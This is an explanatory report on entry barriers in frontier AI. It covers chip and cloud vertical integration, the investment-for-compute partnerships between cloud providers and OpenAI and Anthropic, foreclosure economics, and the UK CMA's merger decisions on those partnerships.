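# Vertical integration, cloud partnerships and chips as entry barriers in frontier AI

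## Why know-how alone may not let a new developer in

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Training and running these models requires compute, which is processing capacity supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. Few developers own enough compute, so most rent it from cloud providers. The largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell AI models and have invested in some of their customers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Most developers depend, directly or through a cloud provider, on chips from Nvidia.

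The competition concern is vertical integration, in which one firm owns successive stages of production. A company might know how to build a frontier model and still fail to enter the market because its competitors control the chips, the data centres and access to customers. Whether that happens depends on what else the company has to buy and whether the sellers gain by refusing to supply it.

### The stages of supply

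*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, describes four stages in the AI supply chain. The first is the supply of accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Nvidia and AMD design these chips and pay the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. In the second stage, cloud providers install the accelerators in data centres, with the power, cooling and networking they require, and rent them out. In the third, developers use that capacity to train models and then for inference, the work of answering users' requests. The fourth is distribution. A model can reach customers through its developer's own chatbot, through another company's search engine or office software, or through a cloud provider's catalogue of models.

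Three firms are present at every stage:

| Firm | Accelerator | Cloud | Own models | Routes to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Android, cloud catalogue |
| Amazon | Trainium | Amazon Web Services | Nova, Ergo | Alexa, cloud catalogue |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | MAI | Microsoft 365, Bing, cloud catalogue |

As of January 2025, when the FTC staff wrote, outsiders could rent these three firms' accelerators but not buy them. A developer that wanted to use TPUs had to rent them from Google, which also competed with it in AI models.

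### What counts as an entry barrier

Economists disagree about what counts as a barrier to entry. Joe Bain, writing in the 1950s, defined it as anything that lets established firms keep prices above the lowest achievable average cost in the long run without attracting newcomers. George Stigler later defined it more narrowly, as a cost that a newcomer must bear and established firms do not. Economies of scale may be a barrier under Bain's definition but not under Stigler's if the newcomer has the same technology, as *What Is a Barrier to Entry?* (2023), on the competition-law blog Truth on the Market, points out. American courts have disagreed too. In 1984 one federal appeals court, in a case against the telephone company AT&T, treated the need for a large capital outlay as an important barrier. Two years later another used Stigler's definition and found no barriers in health insurance.

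The size of a frontier developer's compute bill could be a barrier under Bain's definition. Under Stigler's, it is a barrier only if suppliers charge a newcomer more than other buyers or serve it last. The ownership of the suppliers matters most in such cases.

In *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982), William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out the conditions under which even a single seller could not overcharge. Newcomers must have the same technology and costs as the incumbent, be able to leave without unrecoverable costs, and be able to win customers before the incumbent cuts its price. The standard example was an airline route, since an aircraft that loses money on one route can fly another.

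Frontier AI does not meet the condition on exit, but a failed developer would lose less than the headline costs suggest. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, says a one-gigawatt AI data centre typically needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, and a company that fails at building models can recover much of that by renting out its servers or selling them. It would recover more while demand for chips exceeds supply, as it still did in November 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and less in a glut, which is also when developers are most likely to fail.

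A training run that produces a poor model uses up compute and leaves nothing to resell. The same is true of experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Renting does not always avoid the problem. Under a take-or-pay commitment, the developer must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, so the cost is sunk from the day it signs unless the contract lets it sublet.

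In *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, Richard Schmalensee prefers Bain's definition of a barrier for antitrust purposes. He concludes that economies of scale may create a barrier when they involve sunk costs, but that sunk costs alone may discourage entry without creating one. Training a frontier model involves both economies of scale and sunk costs, since the training run costs the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million.

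The condition on prices also fails. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a newly achieved benchmark score falls by about 66% a quarter at first. At that rate, a developer that starts a three-month training run to match today's best model would finish when that level of performance sells for about a third of today's price.

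### How far know-how has spread

Equal access to technology is the condition that comes closest to being met. The best evidence is from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Several earlier open-weight flagships were two to six months behind at release. Developers may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private, so the real lag could be longer.

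Other estimates of the gap are larger, though still under a year. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with published data and by eight to ten months on private ones, which suggests that public scores overstate their ability.

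However, a short lag does not mean that entry is easy. Amazon made Ergo, which was the leading American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison at 177 days behind.

One disputed way for know-how to spread is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the outputs and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Google has also complained of distillation. Fast Company Middle East reported an allegation that one actor had prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times.

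Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation does not take much data either. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, and MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion from Claude. But smaller copies perform worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition test; a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation also leaves the newcomer dependent on the incumbents, who can withhold their strongest models or offer them only to selected customers.

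Falling costs also help newcomers. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025, but only $0.0004 a question within 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of five to ten times a year. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, but on either estimate, last year's frontier capability is now cheap to supply.

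The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that open models threaten frontier developers less than they appear to, because the developers' own systems also keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance (Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). A newcomer that downloads a free model avoids the cost of training it, but still has to sell its service against rivals whose prices are falling just as fast.

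### Why a free model still needs compute

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill three terabytes of memory. A top accelerator holds a few hundred gigabytes, so a single copy needs a group of accelerators, and a popular service needs many copies. Open models are also not necessarily cheaper to run. In tests on office-type tasks, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the previous version second, behind Claude Fable 5, but found that it cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

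Improving the model takes still more compute, because a developer has to run experiments to find out which methods work and let the model learn from its own trial and error. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The gap is hard to close by copying, because large developers also read what small ones publish and hire their staff. Distribution also helps developers improve their models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

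Epoch AI concluded that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. But by Epoch's own rough estimates, DeepSeek-R1 used about a tenth of the training compute of o1, the OpenAI model that it followed. Moonshot has also stayed within a few months of the leaders. So far, having less compute has mostly delayed developers rather than kept them out.

### When a supplier gains by refusing a rival

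Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or a route to customers, or worsening the terms on which they get it. FTC staff noted that a cloud provider with a stake in one developer "might consider limiting access to computing resources" for others. They did not find that any provider had done so, and added that the effect would depend partly on what substitutes were available.

Two things have to be true for foreclosure to make sense. The provider must be able to hurt the rival, which it cannot do if the rival simply buys elsewhere. It must also come out ahead. For an outright refusal, a simple test is whether

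D × (s × p + h) > m

Here m is the margin the provider loses on the compute it refuses to sell, and D is the revenue that moves from the rival to the provider's partner as a result. The provider gains from D in two ways. It holds a stake s in the partner, which earns profit p on each dollar of revenue, and it earns a hosting margin h on each extra dollar of the partner's revenue.

In an invented example, refusing the rival costs the provider $40 million in margin and moves $60 million of revenue to the partner, with p at 0.5 and h at 0.2. With a 27% stake (about what Microsoft held in OpenAI after the latter's 2025 restructuring), the provider gains 60 × (0.27 × 0.5 + 0.2), or $20.1 million, which is less than the margin it loses. With full ownership it gains $42 million, so refusal is slightly profitable. The break-even stake is about 93%, so on these numbers a minority investor earns more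 by continuing to sell to its partner's rivals.

If the rival can rent equivalent capacity elsewhere, it keeps its customers and D falls to zero. The provider then loses $40 million by refusing, with no offsetting gain.

Scarcity changes the result more than ownership does. If every data centre is full, the provider can resell the refused compute at the same margin, so m is zero. The hosting gain also disappears, because the capacity used to serve the partner's new customers would have earned the same margin from other customers. The provider's only remaining gain is its share of the partner's profit, 60 × 0.27 × 0.5, or $8.1 million, so refusal is now profitable even with the 27% stake.

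Recent conditions look more like this last case than the others. In a 2023 internal document quoted by FTC staff, one cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed bursts of capacity but could not commit to long contracts. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. But a shortage also shuts out newcomers without anybody intending it, because a provider with full data centres will favour customers who sign for the most capacity over the longest period. From outside, such a refusal looks the same as one meant to keep newcomers out.

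The test leaves some things out. Other customers may leave a provider that has cut somebody off, which raises m. Some of the rival's users will go to a third developer, which lowers D. A partner that runs part of its work on another cloud lowers h. A provider can also offer the rival slower delivery or a worse price instead of refusing to serve it.

### The case for integration, and the replies

Economists associated with the University of Chicago doubted that a monopolist supplier needs to exclude anyone. They argued that a chain of production yields only one monopoly profit, which the supplier can collect through the price of the input.

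In another invented example, compute costs a supplier $20 a unit. Nobody buys the AI service made from it at $100, and each dollar off the price sells one more unit. If developers compete fiercely and have no other costs, they charge customers only what they pay for compute. The supplier earns the most by charging developers $60 a unit, which sells 40 units and makes a profit of $1,600. If it owned the only developer, it would also charge $60 and make $1,600, so it gains nothing by excluding independent developers.

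Integration can even lower prices. Suppose a single developer, independent of the supplier, has market power of its own. The supplier again charges $60, the developer adds its own margin and charges $80, and sales fall to 20 units. Together they make a profit of $1,200. A merged firm would drop the second mark-up and charge customers $60, leaving both its owners and its customers better off.

Partnerships can also protect investment. A chip or data centre designed around one developer's models is worth less to anyone else, so whoever pays for it risks the other party demanding better terms once the money is spent. A shared stake or a long contract reduces that risk. The partnerships include joint work on chips. One participant told the FTC that this work had improved price-performance for the cloud partners, though that is an interested party's own estimate.

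Replies published in 1990 challenged the assumptions. In *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole pointed out that a supplier dealing privately with several buyers has trouble collecting its monopoly profit. With two developers in the example, each would pay well for 20 units if it knew that the other would get only 20. But once the first has signed, the supplier profits by selling the second more than 20. Both developers know this, so both offer less. Total sales settle at about 53 units, the price falls to about $47 and the supplier makes roughly $1,420. If the supplier merges with one developer and refuses to sell to the other, its profit returns to $1,600. Exclusion is therefore profitable, and it raises the price customers pay from about $47 to $60.

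*Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, by Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Steven Salop, covers markets with more than one supplier, which are closer to cloud computing. One of two suppliers merges with a developer and stops bidding for the rival developer's business. The remaining supplier, facing less competition, raises its price. The rival developer stays in the market with higher costs, and the merged firm takes some of its customers.

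Critics objected that the merged supplier would be tempted to go back on this and undercut the other supplier to win the rival's business, so the scheme needs something to bind the merged supplier. A cloud provider that has promised most of its capacity to a partner for years ahead is bound in this way because it has little left to sell to anyone else.

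## What the cloud partnerships exchange, and how their terms changed

Many of the largest promises of computing capacity come from partnerships in which the cloud provider also invests in the developer. FTC staff studied three of these partnerships in 2024, using internal documents from all five companies involved. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. Later deals are far larger but follow much the same pattern.

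### How the money circulates

The cloud provider buys a stake in the developer, and the developer commits to spending much of the money on the provider's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, which was more than Google had invested. One company said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents suggest that more than one of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider listed the chance to win a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

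Suppose a provider invests $4 billion, the developer spends all of it on the provider's cloud, and supplying that compute costs the provider $2.8 billion. The provider has acquired a $4 billion stake at a net cost of $2.8 billion, while a venture fund would have paid the full $4 billion. A provider with spare capacity can therefore outbid other investors. If its data centres are full, the advantage disappears, because it could have sold that compute to others for $4 billion. The risk on the hardware is small in either case. One provider noted internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

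The provider also receives a share of the developer's revenue and a good deal of information. At least one provider saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. The developer gets technical support, a sales channel and discounts on compute, some much larger than those providers advertise. FTC staff could not tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated equally good prices.

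### Parity clauses and the cost of leaving

Some of the agreements required the developer to treat its partner's cloud at least as well as its own service. In at least one case, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud, and could not offer substantially better models to its direct customers. One provider also sought equal prices, features and marketing, and wanted the developer's sales staff to earn as much for sales through the provider's cloud as for direct sales.

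A provider that has helped to fund a model has a commercial reason to want such a clause, because it would otherwise be selling an older version than the developer sells. But the clause removes one of the developer's best ways to win customers for its own service, and it can delay a release if the provider's cloud is not ready.

Contracts can make it expensive for a developer to leave a cloud partner. If a developer still owes $4 billion under a spending commitment, for example, and moves its work elsewhere, it has to pay that sum as well as the cost of the new computing. It may also have to pay egress fees, which cloud providers charge for moving data out.

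The technical obstacles can be just as serious. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Changing chips adds to the work, because neither Amazon's software for its Trainium accelerators nor Nvidia's software runs on other companies' chips. A developer that has built its systems around Trainium has to replace both its cloud and its chip software to leave Amazon.

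### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI buy compute elsewhere only after giving Microsoft the chance to supply it.

Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, under an agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced with its restructuring. Microsoft now held a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

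The October agreement loosened restrictions on OpenAI's compute purchases much more than on its sales. OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies build its models into their software, would remain exclusive to Azure until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. The main exception was for US national security customers. OpenAI could offer ChatGPT from any cloud, but businesses still could not build on its models through Amazon's catalogue.

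In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion up front and the rest subject to conditions. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud. FTC staff had described the same exchange of investment for cloud spending, but on a far smaller scale.

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI ended the remaining exclusivity, and OpenAI became free to sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft kept its stake in OpenAI and a licence to its technology through 2032, which is now non-exclusive. It also kept a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft both cannot and chooses not to support them.

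### Anthropic's three cloud investors

Anthropic never had a single exclusive supplier, and its commitments have grown even faster. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June 2026, with another $15 billion available under a financing facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google obtained an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at Anthropic's public offering price. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure services, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

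These investments bring little formal control. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by strategic business partners. Amazon has also capped its stake at 12%, according to contracts filed with the prospectus and reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). But Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets, which Anthropic has redacted from the public version.

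The same contracts contain a newer form of circular finance. Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting. A $1 billion note left outstanding for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November 2026. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, set out the minimum amounts that it owes each provider:

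| Provider | Minimum | Period | When Anthropic can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft commits such a breach, or fails to deliver a block of capacity (for that block only) |

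All three are take-or-pay commitments, and together they average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. At that rate, six months of revenue would cover a year of these commitments, but Anthropic has many other suppliers to pay.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's customers have made no promise comparable to its own commitment to pay for compute. So far, Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute costs. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that compute and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of it a year later. If revenue growth slowed, the fixed payments would push that ratio back up.

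Anthropic has warned investors that depending on these providers is a risk, because suppliers that also compete with it could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to inform their own strategies (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that any of this has happened. Better evidence that Anthropic takes the dependence seriously is its plan to spend $125.2 billion in rent over five years on data centres, leased through partners who find the sites and power and manage the facilities.

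### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments run from $517 billion, in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, to $900.9 billion, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Between them are Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, with roughly $800 billion, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, with $895.4 billion. They count different things at different dates:

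| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | Before the public filing | Deals made over 11 months (The Information) |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October 2026 | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 (Forlini) |
| Roughly $800 billion | 28 October 2026 | Compute commitments in the first filing (Mowshowitz) |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November 2026 | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September (Rijo) |
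| $900.9 billion | 10 November 2026 | Comparable commitments in the next amendment (EconoTimes) |

From the same filing, Forlini arrived at a total of $542–567 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Forlini separately mentions $125.2 billion of data centre rent and up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX. Adding both to Forlini's total gives $788–813 billion, which may explain the difference.

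None of these totals measures the capacity Anthropic is using now. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. About half falls due after 2030, and some of it as late as 2045.

### Whether several suppliers are enough

No single provider could now easily shut out Anthropic or OpenAI. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together account for only about 31% of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments. Its other suppliers include Akamai, a much smaller cloud company, to which it has committed about $11.6 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding it Up*). Anthropic has also written software that moves its work between Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD.

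OpenAI has also spread its purchases across several providers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed compute contracts at $730.4 billion. Oracle has about 41% of that total, and Microsoft has 34%, or $250 billion. Amazon has about 19%, assuming Anthropic's $110 billion accounts for the rest of Amazon's contracts with the two developers.

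The providers have also done business with their partners' rivals. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI when it agreed to supply and invest in Anthropic, and Amazon backed OpenAI after years of backing Anthropic. The foreclosure test would predict this for a minority investor whose partner's rival can buy elsewhere.

A new developer is in a weaker position. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of contracts in AIStockWire's count. Microsoft and Meta come next, leaving about 2% for all other buyers. The count somewhat overstates the imbalance because it includes contracts at face value, even when that is an upper limit the buyer may never reach, and because small private contracts are unlikely to appear in it. It also leaves out companies' own data centres. Even so, a newcomer will struggle to find a provider that doesn't already have OpenAI or Anthropic as a much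 larger customer.

The partnerships have also grown. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon required Anthropic to spend $4 billion over five years, or $0.8 billion a year. The 2026 contract averages at least $11 billion a year, nearly 14 times as much. Anthropic made the first commitment as a young company with little revenue. A similar company today could still sign a small contract, but would get far less compute than its competitors have.

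AI developers can buy compute at short notice, but it is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments and told investors that it "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. These purchases, together with a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, pushed the company to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic could bear the expense because it bought most of its compute on better terms. A newcomer that cannot credibly promise years of payments may have to buy all its compute on short-term commitments, and would then face a barrier to entry even under Stigler's narrow definition.

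Whether long contracts also leave newcomers with less compute depends on how quickly supply can grow. A firm commitment helps a provider justify building a data centre it might not otherwise have built, so some of the contracted capacity exists only because of the contracts. But chips and power are scarce in the short run, and a chip that goes to Anthropic is unavailable to anyone else. FTC staff found an internal complaint from one provider that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, and that this encouraged hoarding. The complaint dates from 2024 or earlier.

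The commitments could eventually help newcomers. If demand falls short, OpenAI and Anthropic will be paying for capacity they do not need, and they or their providers will have reason to sell it cheaply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile to avoid that outcome.

### Reaching customers

A developer with enough compute still has to sell its model. Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure catalogue and Google's Vertex AI each let business customers choose among models from many developers. A company that already keeps its data on one of these clouds can add a model without moving the data or approving a new supplier.

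In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 48% of its $16.3 billion in revenue (about $7.8 billion) through cloud providers' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. The marketplaces helped a young company reach large customers, but they also gave its competitors a role in almost half its sales.

A cloud provider earns money when customers run outside developers' models on its cloud, and it would lose customers if it offered too few models. It therefore seems less likely to exclude a developer outright than to disadvantage it in subtler ways, such as listing its models less prominently, providing slower technical support or taking a larger cut of each sale. Anthropic can resist this because its customers can find Claude on all three large clouds or buy it directly. A little-known developer has less bargaining power, since few customers would change clouds to follow it.

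Bundling is harder to get around. Microsoft has put AI models into its Microsoft 365 office software, Google has put AI answers at the top of its search results, and Amazon has added a chatbot to its shopping app. These products already have customers, who can start using the AI features without choosing a developer.

Bundling can exclude a better product. Suppose a customer needs only one AI assistant and values an office software company's at $10 a month and a newcomer's at $14, and each costs $5 a month to supply. If the two are sold separately, the newcomer can win by charging a little under $9, even if its rival cuts its price to cost. If the office software includes an assistant at no extra charge, the customer will pay at most $4 to have the newcomer's instead. That is less than it costs to supply, so the newcomer can't win the sale without losing money.

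The example works only if the two assistants are close substitutes. A newcomer whose assistant is worth $20 to the customer could charge up to $10 on top of the bundle and make a profit. Many people also use more than one assistant, and OpenAI built a large audience for ChatGPT without owning a search engine, a phone or an office suite.

Owners of popular products do not always use their own models. Amazon reportedly turned to Claude for its revamped Alexa, Apple added ChatGPT to Siri, and Snap built its chatbot on OpenAI's models. Such deals let a model developer reach millions of people without building a product for them. But the product's owner chooses the supplier, and all three owners chose OpenAI or Anthropic.

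## How competition authorities judged the partnerships

Merger law mostly concerns takeovers, while the cloud partnerships combine minority stakes with long supply contracts. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether these partnerships could still count as mergers. In 2024 and 2025 it decided five cases on deals between an AI developer and Microsoft, Amazon or Google. It concluded that four fell outside its merger powers and cleared the other.

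### The UK test

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a completed deal has to meet three conditions before the CMA can send it for an in-depth investigation:

1. Two businesses have ceased to be distinct, which means that one has gained some degree of control over the other.
2. The target's UK turnover exceeds a threshold (£70 million in 2024), or the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.
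3. The CMA acts within four months of the deal's completion or of learning the material facts, whichever is later.

The CMA assesses whether a deal substantially lessens competition only if the deal meets all of these conditions, so a deal that fails any one of them avoids this assessment even if it is harmful.

A company can control another without owning a majority of its shares, and there are three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect the other company's strategy and behaviour in the market, for example by vetoing its plans. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that strategy and behaviour without holding most of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which is outright legal control. Influence can come from votes, board seats or supplying something the other company cannot do without. A rise from one level to the next counts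 as a new merger.

The 25% test suits mergers between competitors better than vertical deals, because both companies must supply the same thing and the deal must add to their share of it. Amazon's large share of cloud computing does not count if Anthropic rents out no computing capacity. Parliament has since closed part of this gap. Since January 2025 a deal can also qualify for review if one company has a 33% share and more than £350 million of UK turnover and the other has a link to the UK, even if the two companies do not compete. The same reform raised the ordinary turnover threshold to £100 million.

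### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back four days later. Microsoft had offered Altman a job before he returned. The CMA thought Microsoft's part in the reversal might mean it had gained more control over OpenAI. It published its conclusions in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

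The CMA could no longer review the influence Microsoft already had over OpenAI, because the four-month limit had long since passed. It could act only if Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control. The CMA had not investigated the 2019 investment because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK at the time. In February 2023 Microsoft briefed the CMA on its new agreement with OpenAI. The CMA again decided not to investigate, reasoning that Microsoft had probably held material influence since July 2019 and that the new agreement did not change this.

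Microsoft therefore risked little when it admitted during the investigation that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even that much influence.

The CMA worried mostly about harm to Microsoft's competitors. If Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it might deny OpenAI's models to rival cloud providers and software companies. Rival cloud providers might also lose a major customer for AI computing, and Microsoft and OpenAI might compete less with each other in models and chatbots. The CMA did not list the risk that Microsoft would deny compute to a new developer, so even a full investigation might not have resolved it.

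Microsoft had little formal say in how OpenAI was run. Despite its investment, it had no board seat, and its vetoes mostly covered ordinary investor protections. But internal documents showed that it was in regular contact with OpenAI's management and had used its position as the largest funder to influence commercial policy. That influence weakened in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft.

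Compute gave Microsoft more leverage over OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of OpenAI's compute supply to exert "significant pressure", and that Microsoft's conduct had made it harder for OpenAI to work with some companies that used other clouds.

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI could use the technology itself. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product on OpenAI's API instead. But OpenAI did make a deal with Apple and launch a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers. Microsoft seems to have been content with the Apple deal, which weakens it as evidence of OpenAI's independence.

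The CMA judged that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the Altman episode. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft and had given it less than an hour's notice. Microsoft then hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom had threatened to resign. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without this support, but the staff and executives had applied much of the pressure for his return. Microsoft also gave its views on the new board, through Altman, but did not decide who joined it.

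On 5 March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control OpenAI's policy. The CMA gave particular weight to changes in the compute agreement. Microsoft had given up exclusivity over new capacity six weeks earlier, and the CMA thought this made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, even though Azure would still host OpenAI's API exclusively. The CMA assessed the partnership as it stood at the time and did not say whether the earlier terms would have amounted to control.

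Outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was, because the CMA removed much of the evidence from the published version at the companies' request.

The CMA found that it lacked jurisdiction over the partnership, but said that this "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

### Anthropic's two investors

About five months earlier, the CMA had reached the same result for Amazon and Anthropic on quite different grounds. It found no power to review Google's partnership with Anthropic either, but the two deals did not fail the same test:

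| Partnership | Decision | Control | UK turnover test | 25% share test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Undecided | Not met | Not met |
| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Not met | Undecided |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but not de facto control | Undecided | Undecided |

In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million. It also found no product or service of which Amazon and Anthropic together supplied at least 25%. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, had argued that the two overlapped only in developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as Claude, and that this field had over 300 competitors. The number of competitors is weak evidence of their size,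 but the CMA reached the same conclusion through its own analysis.

The CMA therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, although some evidence suggested it did. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, was its primary cloud provider and had the right to advise its management on significant business issues.

Google had similar rights to advise Anthropic, but in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) the CMA found that they did not amount to material influence. Google held non-voting shares and had no board seat. Other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also had other sources of compute, funding and distribution, and its internal documents did not show it deferring to Google. The CMA did not settle whether Anthropic's main cloud provider had material influence.

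The case also showed how easily an authority can miss such rights. Google and Anthropic signed the first version of their side agreement in October 2022, but the CMA learned of the rights it contained only in April 2024, while examining Amazon.

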